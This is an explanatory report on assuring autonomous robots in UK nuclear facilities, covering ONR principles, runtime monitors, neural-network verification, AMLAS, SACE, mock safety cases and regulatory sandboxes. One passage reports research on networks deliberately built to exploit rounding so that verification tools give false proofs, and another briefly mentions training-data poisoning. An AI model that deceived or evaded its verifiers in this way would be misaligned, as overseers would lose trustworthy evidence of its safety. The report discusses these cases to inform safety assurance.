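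A governor can catch only the mistakes that its inputs reveal. If the classifier mistakes a puddle of contaminated water for dry floor, the governor lets the robot through because the laser detects no obstacle. The developer still has to list the hazards and find an independent way to detect each one.

The slides *Autonomy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Topics and Challenges* trace the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1996, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a more complex one. They also mention a more recent version called "doer/checker".

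ONR already had a similar rule for separating control from protection, which it taught at the 2018 workshop. Its slides began with a single computer that read the angle of a joint and drove its motor. The slides then showed protection on a second computer with its own sensor. In a later version, the protection system measured torque instead of angle, ran on a different type of chip and applied a brake, which made one fault much less likely to disable both systems. ONR acknowledged that such separation might be difficult in a robot.

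The white paper is less strict, saying only that separate hardware "may be appropriate" for a monitor. A governor that shares a computer with the classifier could fail at the same time as the classifier, so a developer who followed only the white paper might not meet ONR's normal expectations.

### Where to spend the strongest checks

Formal methods can give very strong evidence about software, but they take specialist effort. The white paper recommends ranking components by how much safety depends on them and using the strongest methods on the highest-ranked ones, so that developers don't conclude they have to verify a whole robot mathematically. In the patrol robot, the software that decides whether to approach the drums would rank above the software that draws a map for the operator.

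Engineers call a machine with such a mixture of components a "mixed-criticality" system. On a nuclear site, however, "criticality" refers to a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the principles use "importance to the system's safety" instead. The approach fits ONR's practice of sorting safety functions into three categories and equipment into three classes, with stricter engineering for the more important ones.

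Even the strongest method has weaknesses, so the authors recommended combining three kinds of evidence in what they called corroborative verification and validation:

- Formal methods can cover every case, but often only in a simplified model of the robot.
- Physical tests use the real robot in a real place, but can cover only a few situations.
- Simulation covers many more situations than physical tests, but may misrepresent things such as friction.

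Each kind of evidence can expose a false assumption in another. A formal proof might show that the patrol robot always stays clear of the drums, provided its position estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres. A simulation might then produce an error of 0.4 metres in an aisle where all the shelves look alike. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption would be false, so the engineers would have to improve the position sensor or widen the safety margin and repeat the proof. Trials in the store can show whether the simulated aisle resembles the real one.

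The authors cited a 2017 study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in support of simulation. Using a crude simulation, the researchers reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that had occurred in a robot's field test. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one robot and bugs that engineers already knew about. Finding unknown bugs in simulation may be harder.

The tools used for checking can fail too. A testing framework may contain programming errors, as can the software it tests, and a model checker, which searches every state of a formal model, may run out of memory. Where a missed error would matter, the white paper recommends precautions such as using a second, independent tool.

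Checks before deployment also depend on assumptions about the robot's surroundings. The authors called the difference between those assumptions and actual conditions the "reality gap". In MASCOT's reactor, for example, a movement plan may be correct for the reactor as built but send an arm into the wall after the reactor has warped. To deal with this gap, the authors recommended runtime monitors, which compare what the robot is doing with what it should be doing. A monitor can record a problem, alert an operator or put the robot into a safe state.

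### The choices in the text

The white paper is an add-on to existing standards. This kept it to 27 pages and avoided a second set of rules for motors, wiring and ordinary software, but it also makes the paper of little use alone. For example, it sets out what developers should assess when choosing materials for a radioactive environment, but not which materials to use. RAIN Hub listed detailed guidance on materials as possible future work, along with step-by-step methods and the question of who is legally responsible when a robot has no clear user.

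The white paper was intended for developers, although licensees must justify the robot and inspectors must judge it. Developers make the decisions that are hardest to reverse. If a company trains a neural network to control the whole robot, the licensee cannot easily add transparency when it writes the safety case. Luckcuck's test for developers was "How will you explain it to the regulator?"

The white paper advised developers to use machine learning and other opaque statistical techniques only where necessary. It also advised them to measure how often a neural network misclassifies its inputs and to test whether small changes to an input alter the result. Two images that look the same to a person should get the same label. Where the software is unpredictable, formally verified monitors should keep the robot within defined limits.

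They were even more cautious about learning after deployment and said developers should avoid it "unless absolutely necessary". Evidence gathered before deployment may not hold once the software has changed.

### Did the academics recommend their own speciality?

All three academics specialised in verifying autonomous systems, and the paper favours software that suits their methods. It gives agent-based autonomy as an example of an approach likely to be easier to verify than machine learning. An agent here is a program that chooses among explicit actions according to what it perceives. Dennis had helped develop a tool that checks such programs. The corroborative approach came from a 2020 article Fisher had co-written.

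The academics openly wanted verification to be used more widely. In a 2017 talk at Lancaster University, Fisher said he did not mind who wrote the rules as long as someone wrote rules that "we can then verify", according to a listener's notes, *Responsible Autonomy*. Luckcuck and Farrell said in 2020 that one aim of the nuclear guidelines was to explain the merits of forms of verification that might be new to the industry. After the guidelines were published, *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck, 2022) called for regulators and policymakers to set and enforce minimum standards for transparency and verification.

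Luckcuck's later paper with Taylor and Farrell, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2022), shows the kind of design these preferences can lead to. It proposed a robot whose main decisions come from an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. It limited machine learning to narrow functions such as classifying images. In the paper's example, an inspector asks a rover in a nuclear waste store why it cannot go to a certain point. The agent tries out the instruction without moving the rover and replies that the point is too close to a drum. The proposal is attractive for an inspector, but it was only a design, with no working robot. It also relied on the kind of agent that Dennis's tool can check.

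Other researchers might have started from machine learning. The University of York developed a method called AMLAS, which builds safety evidence into each stage of developing a machine-learning component. York had helped organise the first workshop, but none of the white paper's six authors were from York. The white paper does not cite AMLAS, which York published only in February 2021, when the paper had been in draft for months.

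ONR already wanted most of what the academics recommended, which is the best reply to the objection. In its slides at the 2018 workshop, before the drafting began, ONR called for independent checks of finished software, including static analysis, which examines the code without running it. It also called for tests that engineers could trace back to the specification, and for protection separate from control. These expectations came from rules for conventional computer systems, not from the academics' research. Adelard's separate study for ONR reached similar conclusions about avoiding complexity and continued learning.

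Hostility to AI at ONR doesn't explain the caution either. One stated aim of White's (2023) talk, *Regulatory decision making on Nuclear Systems containing artificial intelligence*, was to explore why regulators should encourage AI for nuclear safety.

The recommendations are also more moderate than the objection suggests. The white paper accepts that formal methods are "not always possible or practicable", and it allows machine learning if a monitor keeps it within limits. In the nuclear industry, the usual alternative to verifying software was to distrust all of it and rely on physical barriers. The white paper keeps the barriers and tries to show that some software could deserve trust as well. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) later applied the principles to a mock safety case for an imaginary robot that combined both kinds of AI.

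ONR's existing rules therefore justify the preference for software that people can analyse, but they do not by themselves justify putting formal methods first. The academics' background probably shaped that choice, and it may also have shaped what they left out. The paper offers developers who need machine learning for a camera advice on testing and containing the finished component, but little on building it well. None of the 42 principles explains how to choose or check training data, the subject on which Adelard found the clearest gap in ONR's rules that same year.

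## Writing principles that can be checked

An inspector can use a principle only if they can tell whether a developer has followed it. "Robots should be safe near walls" gives the inspector nothing to test. A checkable principle states the part of the system it covers, the property that part should have, the conditions in which the property should hold, and the evidence that would show that it does. It also needs a verb that shows how strongly it binds the developer.

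The remote-control principle in the 2021 white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, has all five elements, although one is weak.

| Element | In the remote-control principle |
|---|---|
| Object | The remote-control link, which counts as part of the system |
| Property | An operator can use it to work the robot or make it safe |
| Condition | The autonomous software has failed |
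| Evidence | A demonstration that the link is "adequately safe" |
| Verb | Should |

The principle is weakest on evidence, because it doesn't set a method or a standard for "adequately safe". One developer might offer a week of radio tests and another a full reliability analysis. An inspector could still ask the developer to switch off the software halfway along a route and see whether the operator can bring the robot back.

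The verbs matter because the white paper uses several of them and its glossary defines none. For robots in general, runtime monitors "could" check behaviour against requirements, so a developer can omit them without departing from the principle. For robots with unpredictable components such as machine learning, verified monitors "should" enforce the safety limits, which makes them recommended rather than optional.

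Qualifiers can weaken a "should". Under one principle, developers should avoid letting a system learn after deployment "unless absolutely necessary", but the principle doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. Assessors could check compliance more easily if the principle also required developers to record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

### A barrier made of software

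One of the easiest principles to check concerns a barrier that exists only in software, like the patrol robot's buffer zone. In the white paper, the zone surrounds a physical barrier such as a wall, which still contains the robot if the software fails. The zone makes the robot less likely to get stuck against the wall and need a person to go in and free it. The white paper suggests checking the zone by analysing the robot's reaction and braking time at its maximum speed.

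Suppose a robot has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and a braking deceleration of 1.0 metre per second squared. It travels 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 metres before the brakes act and 0.8² ÷ (2 × 1.0) = 0.32 metres while braking, which makes 0.52 metres. If its position estimate can be wrong by 0.15 metres, it needs 0.67 metres. The developer might set the zone at 0.70 metres and make this claim:

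*When the robot drives towards the wall on a dry floor at up to 0.8 metres per second, it stops before touching the wall, provided that its position estimate is wrong by no more than 0.15 metres.*

Each number in the claim then needs its own evidence.

| What the claim relies on | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Top speed of 0.8 m/s | Tests of the speed limiter, including on any slope in the building |
| Reaction time of 0.25 s | The longest delay measured while the robot's computer is fully loaded |
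| Deceleration of 1.0 m/s² | Braking trials on the actual floor with the heaviest load and worn tyres |
| Position error of 0.15 m | Comparison with an independent measurement throughout the building |
| A stop command at 0.70 m | A formal proof, or exhaustive tests, of the software that triggers the brakes |

The words "on a dry floor" are part of the claim. If a leak reduces the deceleration to 0.6 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.73 metres to stop and hits the wall even with a perfect position estimate. The developer could widen the zone to 0.90 metres, which also allows for the position error. It could instead lower the speed limit to 0.65 metres per second, at which the robot needs about 0.66 metres in all.

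The principle's suggested check covers reaction and braking but not position error, so a developer who followed it exactly could build a system that stops at 0.52 metres. The principle also uses only the verb "can", so a developer may leave out the software barrier.

### Inputs that look the same to a person

Another principle in the white paper is that a neural network should classify two inputs as the same if a person would. This principle has a stronger verb but is much harder to check.

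Read literally, this covers only the inputs the developer used to train the network. The developer could run the training images through the network again and count the mismatches, but that would prove little, because a network can do well on its training images and badly on new ones.

The principle is almost impossible to meet for new images. A person recognises a waste drum in bright light or in shadow, from the front or from above, but no developer can promise that a network will always do so. Consistency also isn't enough for safety, because a network that labelled every image "clear floor" would satisfy the principle, and the robot would still drive into a drum.

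The white paper softens the demand by calling for analysis "to the extent possible". It also describes a narrower property, that two inputs that look identical to a person should get the same label, and points to formal definitions of it. The usual definition is local robustness. An engineer chooses an image *x*₀ and a limit *ε* on how much each pixel's value may change. The network is robust at *x*₀ if it gives the same label to every image *x* for which |*xᵢ* − *x*₀*ᵢ*| ≤ *ε* at every pixel *i*.

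An assessor can check local robustness, but the check uses a number, *ε*, in place of a person's judgement of whether two images look alike. A slight camera movement may change many pixel values by far more than *ε*, even though the new image looks much the same to a person.

### What neural-network verification can prove

Verification tools try to prove local robustness for every image within the limit at once. For each wrong label, the tool calculates a guaranteed minimum for the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. If every minimum is above zero, no permitted change can alter the label. If any minimum is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the estimate may be too cautious. Many tools then split the problem into smaller parts and try again until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

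Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven did in 2026. Each task has one network, one property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In both years the organisers called the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

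*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fastest methods can handle networks with millions of neurons but usually become less effective as the permitted change grows. They also work less well when the limit applies to the total change in an image rather than to each pixel separately. The permitted images then form a ball, which many tools enclose in a box to simplify the calculation. These tools therefore have to prove the property for many images outside the permitted set. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the corners of the box are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

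Chiu and colleagues developed a tighter method and tried it on five networks that recognise handwritten digits or small photographs. The method raised verified accuracy by between 17% and 57.5% over the best earlier methods. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which the method can prove that no permitted change alters the label. This is rapid progress, but the images are far simpler than the view from a robot's camera.

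A proof may also not hold on the computer that runs the network. Computers round numbers, so a network's output can depend on the computer's precision and the order of the calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such details and use them to mislead verification tools, and every tool they tested was vulnerable. They designed these networks to deceive, so the finding doesn't mean that an ordinary network would behave this way, but it matters to a licensee that buys a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust.

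Rounding also caused problems in the competition. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so in principle a proof of a claim and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to respect the input limits exactly and ran each one in a fixed software environment. They acknowledged that borderline cases might still give different results in other environments.

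In 2026, then, a developer may be able to prove that a classifier's label is stable under small, specified changes to chosen images. It cannot prove that the classifier will recognise every drum. A checkable version of the principle might read:

*For each image in an agreed test set, the developer should show by proof or test that a change in brightness of up to 20 per cent does not alter the label. The developer should use the robot's own hardware and report how many images gave neither a proof nor a counterexample.*

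This covers much less than the original, and the robot would still need a governor to catch the classifier's other mistakes. But an inspector could tell whether the developer had done it.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of engineers, academics, toolmakers and regulators, chose a different format. Its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) writes assurance objectives, which describe outcomes that a developer should achieve and support with evidence. The first version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), was meant as a first step towards recognised good practice. The group had worked from theory, and nobody had yet used the objectives.

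The first version dealt only with computations, such as route planning in a self-driving car. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2020) added two levels. The architecture level covers the checks that help the system tolerate errors in a computation, such as a sanity check on the planned route. The platform level covers what the whole machine, in this case the car, should and should not do.

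The objectives cover training data, which the white paper's 42 principles largely leave out. SASWG (2022), the third version, has four objectives on the data or simulated environment that a developer uses for training:

- "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately."
- "Pre-processing methods do not introduce errors."
- "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour."
- The system has protection against harm from distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs in service differ from those in training.

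These sentences are too general to check by themselves. Each comes with a discussion of why the objective matters and examples of how a developer might meet it. The examples for the objective on acquiring data include guarding against an attacker who plants corrupted samples and dealing with disagreement over labels. For instance, the people labelling images could class someone walking beside a bicycle as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and they need to treat such cases consistently.

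The examples are not compulsory, and the user must fill in the missing details. According to SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), users should explain and justify how they interpret words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" in their own case. An assessor therefore checks the developer's interpretation before the evidence. Leaving these words open lets one text serve cars, robots and medical software, but two developers may set themselves very different standards. A developer can also argue that an objective needs only light treatment, and the 2022 version illustrates how the effort might vary with how critical the system is.

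After people had applied the 2020 version to several projects, SASWG clarified one objective to read "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined" and found that it could drop the next one. It also reworded an objective that had referred to "training, test and verification data". That phrase suited supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, but not systems that learn by trial and error. The new wording refers to inputs that are inconsistent with training. A principle that names a particular technique is easier to check but may need rewriting when developers adopt a different technique.

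### AMLAS and the machine-learning component

The University of York's AMLAS is a procedure for producing a safety case for one machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into six stages and 18 activities, and illustrates it with software that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car.

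| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Defines the component's role, surroundings and safety requirements | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measures suited to machine learning | Score at least 0.90 for detection, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Remove German signs that do not appear on British roads |
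| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and records the reasons for its choices | Choose the best balance between missed signs and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not used | Find the level of fog at which the model fails |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the model in the finished system and plans monitoring | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer |

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a section of a safety case with blanks for the details. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram that links claims to arguments, assumptions and evidence. The top claim in the first pattern is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For the patrol robot, the team would write "the drum detector" in the brackets and attach descriptions of the robot, the store and the requirements.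 An assessor can see at once whether a blank is unfilled or a claim has no evidence below it.

The data stage is the most direct answer to the gap in the white paper. The team sets requirements for four qualities:

- Relevance: the data resembles what the component will meet in service.
- Accuracy: the labels and measurements are correct.
- Balance: each class has enough examples.
- Completeness: the data covers the range of expected conditions.

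Completeness can require samples of many combinations of conditions. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations before the team rules out any that could not occur. Paterson and colleagues call for samples of each viable combination, and suggest using synthetic images where real ones are scarce.

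The numbers in the requirements need as much scrutiny as the evidence. If the detector misses a sign in 5% of frames and each miss is independent, it misses the sign in three consecutive frames about once in 8,000 times. But misses are often related, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the real figure could be much worse. The detection score of 0.90 is also an average that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The team must show that a model with this score meets the separate safety requirement for each type of error. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety measures among the open questions.

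Formal verification plays a modest role in AMLAS. In 2025 Paterson and colleagues judged that it did not scale to the networks in many industrial products, and warned that robustness to small pixel changes may have little real meaning. They prefer to verify robustness to changes that people can recognise, such as fog. In an illustrative result, the detector meets its requirement until fog reaches 0.5 on their scale. The team can then ask whether the car will meet thicker fog, which is more useful for a safety case than asking how much one pixel may vary.

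### SACE and the whole system

A good classifier does not make a robot safe, because the brakes may fail or the robot may leave the area it was designed for. York therefore developed a companion procedure for the whole machine, first issued in 2022. The current edition is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE has 31 activities in eight stages:

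1. Define where and how the system will operate.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, including those that its decisions could cause.
3. Define a safe way of operating that deals with those scenarios.
4. Derive safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets them.
6. Manage failures that could be hazardous.
7. Deal with operation outside the defined conditions.
8. Verify the system.

The safety case starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The main argument then divides into one claim about operation within the defined conditions and another about operation outside them. For the robot with the software barrier, the calculation of 0.67 metres supports the first claim, because the defined conditions include a dry floor. A wet floor is outside those conditions, so the team also has to show that the robot can recognise the change and has a plan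 to keep the risk low, such as slowing down or handing control to an operator.

SACE also marks points where the team must justify its confidence in the argument. For example, the team must show that the robot deals with every hazard on a list and give reasons to believe that the list is complete. When the system includes machine learning, an AMLAS safety case for that component fits inside the SACE case for the whole system, according to *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, a notice from Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that funded the York programme.

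SACE uses a stricter verb than the white paper. In SACE, "shall" marks a required element, and notes and examples only clarify it. But York offers SACE purely as guidance, so the requirements apply only to people who choose to follow it. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that the team already has an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", which leaves the hardest judgement to others. On a British nuclear site, that definition would have to come from the ALARP test and ONR's principles. SACE covers only the work before deployment and one autonomous system at a time.

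### Regulators' part and the record of use

Regulators had a smaller part in these texts than in the white paper. The objectives came from specialists in industry, government agencies and academia, according to a SASWG flyer. The group intended the objectives for regulators, among other readers, and expected them to inform discussions with regulators. It wrote little about legal requirements because it meant the objectives to supplement an organisation's existing safety management system, and it left out certification details because these vary between sectors. It stated that its members' views were not necessarily those of their employers. York's researchers wrote AMLAS and SACE. Industry experts helped them develop AMLAS, according to The Engineer's *AMLAS strengthen safety case of ML for autonomous systems*.

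Public bodies took up AMLAS after York had written it. Paterson and colleagues report that it supported guidance from Dstl and the National Health Service in England, and ISO PAS 8800, an international document on AI in road vehicles. Early users included NHS Digital and the British Standards Institution, according to Silicon Republic, and AMLAS later featured in the nuclear regulators' sandbox. This suggests that regulators can use a text they did not co-write if assessors find it useful.

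AMLAS also has the best record of use on actual systems. Researchers have applied it to software that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, to automatic braking for pedestrians and to a wildfire alert system. The wildfire study shares an author with AMLAS, so it is weaker evidence than the braking study, which Paterson and colleagues describe as independent. Another team used AMLAS for software that helps diagnose prostate cancer and is now in clinical trials and clinical use. In service, the software sometimes identified cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, and it led them to reconsider their hazard analysis.

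There is less evidence for the other two. In 2022 SASWG did not yet consider its objectives "proven through use", and its change history does not name the projects that had applied them. In the July 2026 edition of SACE, Hawkins and colleagues still referred to planned case studies that would provide fuller examples.

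## Trying the principles on a mock safety case

A clearly worded principle may still be unworkable when someone applies it to a particular machine. Writing a mock safety case for a specific job in a specific place, without seeking regulatory approval, can reveal the problem before a developer builds a robot to fit the principle.

Two British nuclear researchers wrote a safety case for an imaginary robot in a fuel storage pond, and ONR and the Environment Agency later ran two regulatory sandboxes. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use of a technology for a limited time, with no formal decision at the end. Only the pond safety case built directly on the 2021 white paper. The sandboxes examined the broader question of whether companies could justify AI under the existing nuclear rules.

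### An imaginary robot in a fuel pond

RAIN had built real robots, but they offered little to test the principles on. One, Vega, surveyed contamination in a vent channel at Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland. A person drove it by remote control, and the only significant hazard was contamination of the robot itself, according to RAIN's workshop page *16th March 2022 at Culham Science Centre* (2022). A pond robot called A2I2 had a harder job, but its team had tried it only away from nuclear sites and had analysed the safety of just one component.

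Christopher Anderson and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester therefore wrote a mock safety case for a hypothetical robot loosely based on A2I2. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* describes the robot as a vessel that surveys a pond where spent reactor fuel sits in more than 10 metres of water. Its software combines machine learning with explicit rules. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on the safety case, and Anderson presented it at the Culham workshop straight after Luckcuck presented the white paper.

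The robot could splash contaminated water, break down where nobody could reach it, ignite hydrogen at the surface or hit something. The published case covers only collisions. *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments* (Anderson, 2022) explains that a collision could damage the pond's lining and let contaminated liquid leak from the top 5 centimetres. The researchers estimated from experience of such ponds that the resulting dose would be below 2 millisieverts, less than the average person in Britain receives from all sources in a year. They thought the same precautions would suit doses of up to 20 millisieverts.

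The pond had other protection too. An outer containment could hold everything that might leak, and workers within 10 metres of the edge would wear protective clothing. Anderson suggested that the robot might need no collision guard if analysis showed it could not hit the lining hard enough to cause damage. Suppose the robot weighs 30 kilograms and moves at 0.3 metres per second. Its energy is ½ × 30 × 0.3² = 1.35 joules, about that of a 1-kilogram weight dropped from 14 centimetres. If the lining and the pond's contents can withstand that, the collision is harmless however unreliable the software is. A developer who started with the software principles could spend months verifying a route planner before doing this calculation.

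### Switches or verified rules

For the rest of the case, Anderson and Dennis assumed that the collision did need a guard, and they offered two designs.

Method 1 surrounds the robot with feelers like a cat's whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it trips a small switch that cuts power to the propellers. The device is simple enough that engineers can predict how it behaves and how often it fails. The researchers were "reasonably certain" that developers could already use it.

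The whiskers can stop the robot but cannot steer it away. If they stopped it often, the parts would wear out and operators might start to ignore or disable the whiskers, so the navigation software must still be fairly good. The designer also has to allow for how far the robot coasts after losing power, because a 0.3-metre whisker will not prevent a collision if the robot coasts for 0.4 metres.

Method 2 lets the robot take evasive action. A machine-learning classifier looks for obstacles in camera images, and a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor also looks for them. If either detects something (one-out-of-two voting), a controller with explicit rules chooses a manoeuvre. Like the white paper's governor, the controller has rules that engineers can check mathematically.

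Suppose that the separate sensor misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the classifier misses 1 in 10. If the misses are independent, both devices miss the same obstacle with probability 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A safety case can use that figure only if the licensee can justify the classifier's 1 in 10, and Anderson and Dennis did not think anyone could yet do that for such a component. Without that justification, the calculation has to assume that the classifier always misses, so the claim stays at 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

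Independence is doubtful as well. Mist over a warm pond could blind both a camera and a laser. Even if the classifier misses only 1 in 10 obstacles overall, it might miss half of those that the sensor misses. The combined figure would then be 0.001 × 0.5, or once in 2,000. Engineers call this common cause failure, and ONR has a separate guide for inspectors on using diverse and segregated equipment to guard against it.

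The robot must also avoid the obstacle after detecting it. If the controller and propellers fail in one of every 1,000 manoeuvres, the robot fails to avoid an obstacle about once in 500 times without credit for the classifier and about once in 900 with it. The apparent tenfold gain from crediting the classifier would therefore cut the failure rate by less than half. The classifier may still be worth having, since it could spot obstacles from further away and reduce how often the robot relies on the last-moment sensor.

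The tools for Method 2 were not ready. The researchers' example, MCAPL, is academic software that includes a model checker and depends on the programming language Java, but a nuclear developer would want a language and an operating system designed for safety-critical work. Anderson and Dennis also knew of no tool that could prove from a program's actual code that it would act within a time limit. They proposed a timer that would trigger a complete stop, as in Method 1, if the controller was too slow.

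This result made it hard to follow the white paper's advice that developers use the strongest verification on the most critical software. For a collision in a pond, a ring of switches was fit for nuclear use, but the tools that could supply the strongest proof were not.

Dennis's group has since built a small part of Method 2. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) gave a wheeled inspection robot one verified rule, to stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. They proved that whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles around while the robot drove, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

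"Eventually" is a serious weakness, because a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The safety program also shared a computer and a laser sensor with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledged that a hardware cut-off could do the same job, and that licensees or regulators would have to accept the tools before anyone used them on a site. Method 1 is still easier to justify for a plain stop, but they hope to move on to tasks that simple hardware cannot do, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

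### The 2023 sandbox

The pond case had two authors and covered one hazard. In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency tried a larger exercise with operators, AI specialists and other regulators. ONR reported that a government grant of £170,950 covered most of the cost. The nuclear industry's forum on control systems paid Adelard to write the mock cases.

A panel of experts had advised the regulators to look at specific uses rather than at AI in general. The panel scored its members' suggestions and chose two. One was AI that helps engineers find defects in a plant's structures. The other was AI that controls a robot inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material.

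The regulators first planned three workshops, each more detailed than the last, but dropped this plan because serious problems might have surfaced only at the end, according to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, the report on the project. Instead, they held one fast "sprint" workshop on the whole of both cases, in which participants picked four difficult topics for each use. Smaller groups then examined those topics in "deep dives", asking what evidence each part of the case would need, whether anyone was likely to have it, and whether anything would rule out the use under current regulation. Groups of about 15 people worked best.

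Adelard's mock case began with the claim that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. The claims beneath it were that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start and that it will go on meeting them. Adelard added a side-claim that a system which meets the requirements is safe. With machine learning, people can easily overlook this link, because a developer may hit an accuracy target that has little to do with the hazard.

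Human inspectors, supported by modelling, were finding about 90% of defects. An AI system could advise them where to look, or it could decide which places they need not inspect. The same software needs much stronger evidence in the second role, because wrongly skipping a component can leave a crack undetected, while an unnecessary inspection wastes an inspector's time. For the most safety-critical structures, ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument.

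The group also listed changes that could make the AI's output invalid over time, including physical changes, such as ageing components, and changes in people. For example, engineers may become more or less willing to tolerate a certain kind of defect. A system trained on their old judgements would then be out of date, even if the plant and the software had stayed the same.

Participants found the original proposal, for AI to "optimise robotic movements", too vague and too simple to be worth studying. They replaced it with a robotic glovebox that processes highly radioactive material. In one version, a person operates the arms remotely and the AI resists dangerous movements. In the other, the robot works by itself under remote supervision.

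Participants did not think anyone could quantify the AI component's reliability. ONR and the Environment Agency recommended setting the component's probability of failure to 1 where its failure could have significant consequences. The no-credit sum for the pond robot uses this value.

If the AI might move the arm in any way, the cabinet has to withstand every force the arm could exert in a fault. The group's main engineering change was therefore to replace the glovebox with a containment that met this requirement. Using a weaker arm was another option. The mock case turned the white paper's advice to compare a robot's strength with a person's into a design requirement.

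The group shared the white paper's caution about software that keeps learning, and gave a more specific legal reason for it. Nuclear site licences have conditions on modifying plant and on operating instructions. A system that changes its own behaviour may in effect be modifying the plant without the required checks. Participants recommended locking the software down and controlling every change. They also found little good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI in service.

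The two uses produced very different lists of difficult topics. ONR and the Environment Agency took this as a sign that principles would suit AI better than prescriptive rules. The inference is reasonable, but it comes from only two cases, and both regulators already regulated mainly by setting goals.

### Welds and waste, 2025–26

The next sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026, with money from a government fund for regulators' AI projects. It brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations, according to ONR. This time the companies supplied much more detail about systems they hoped to use. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes these systems.

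| Use | What the AI does | What checks the AI | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld radiographs | Separates films with defects from clear ones, then serious defects from acceptable ones | A radiographer reviews the films with serious defects and a sample of the others | Target: find 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence |
| Waste sludge | Judges from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is, and advises how far to fill a storage skip | An operator makes the decision | Target: at least two drops right in every set of three |
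| Waste sorting | Picks out particular items by sight | A gamma-ray detector checks the items it picks | Finds about 80% of items at present |

The industry had strong financial reasons to be interested. It estimated savings of about £20 million on the radiographs for a typical new power station, £100 million to £500 million on the sludge and more than £400 million on the sorting.

After introductory sessions, including one on AMLAS, each use case went through three kinds of workshop. A two-hour online meeting settled what the companies wanted to do and what evidence they would need. A half-day online sprint refined the problem and a draft of the mock case. A full day in person then dealt with the hardest parts and compared AI with conventional methods. The mock cases used three main claims, taken over from Adelard's design:

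- The requirements are sufficiently defined for the system.
- The system meets the requirements initially.
- The system meets the requirements in the future.

Each claim raises problems that a general principle about testing would not bring out.

**Requirements.** The sludge target could mean that the system must get two drops right in every set, or only on average. Software that judges 80% of drops correctly, with independent errors, would get at least two right in about 90% of sets (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). It would meet the target on average but miss it in about one set out of ten.

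The sorting target has a different gap, because the design described in the report does not explain what happens to items the AI misses. Waste managers separate intermediate-level from low-level waste, and the existing manual process never puts an item in the wrong category. The companies want AI to work faster and be just as accurate. If the AI finds 80 of the 100 items it is looking for, the gamma-ray detector checks only those 80. Putting the other 20 with the more radioactive waste would cost money, while putting them with the less radioactive waste would be a safety and environmental failure. The safety case has to explain where missed items go before anyone can decide whether 80% is good enough.

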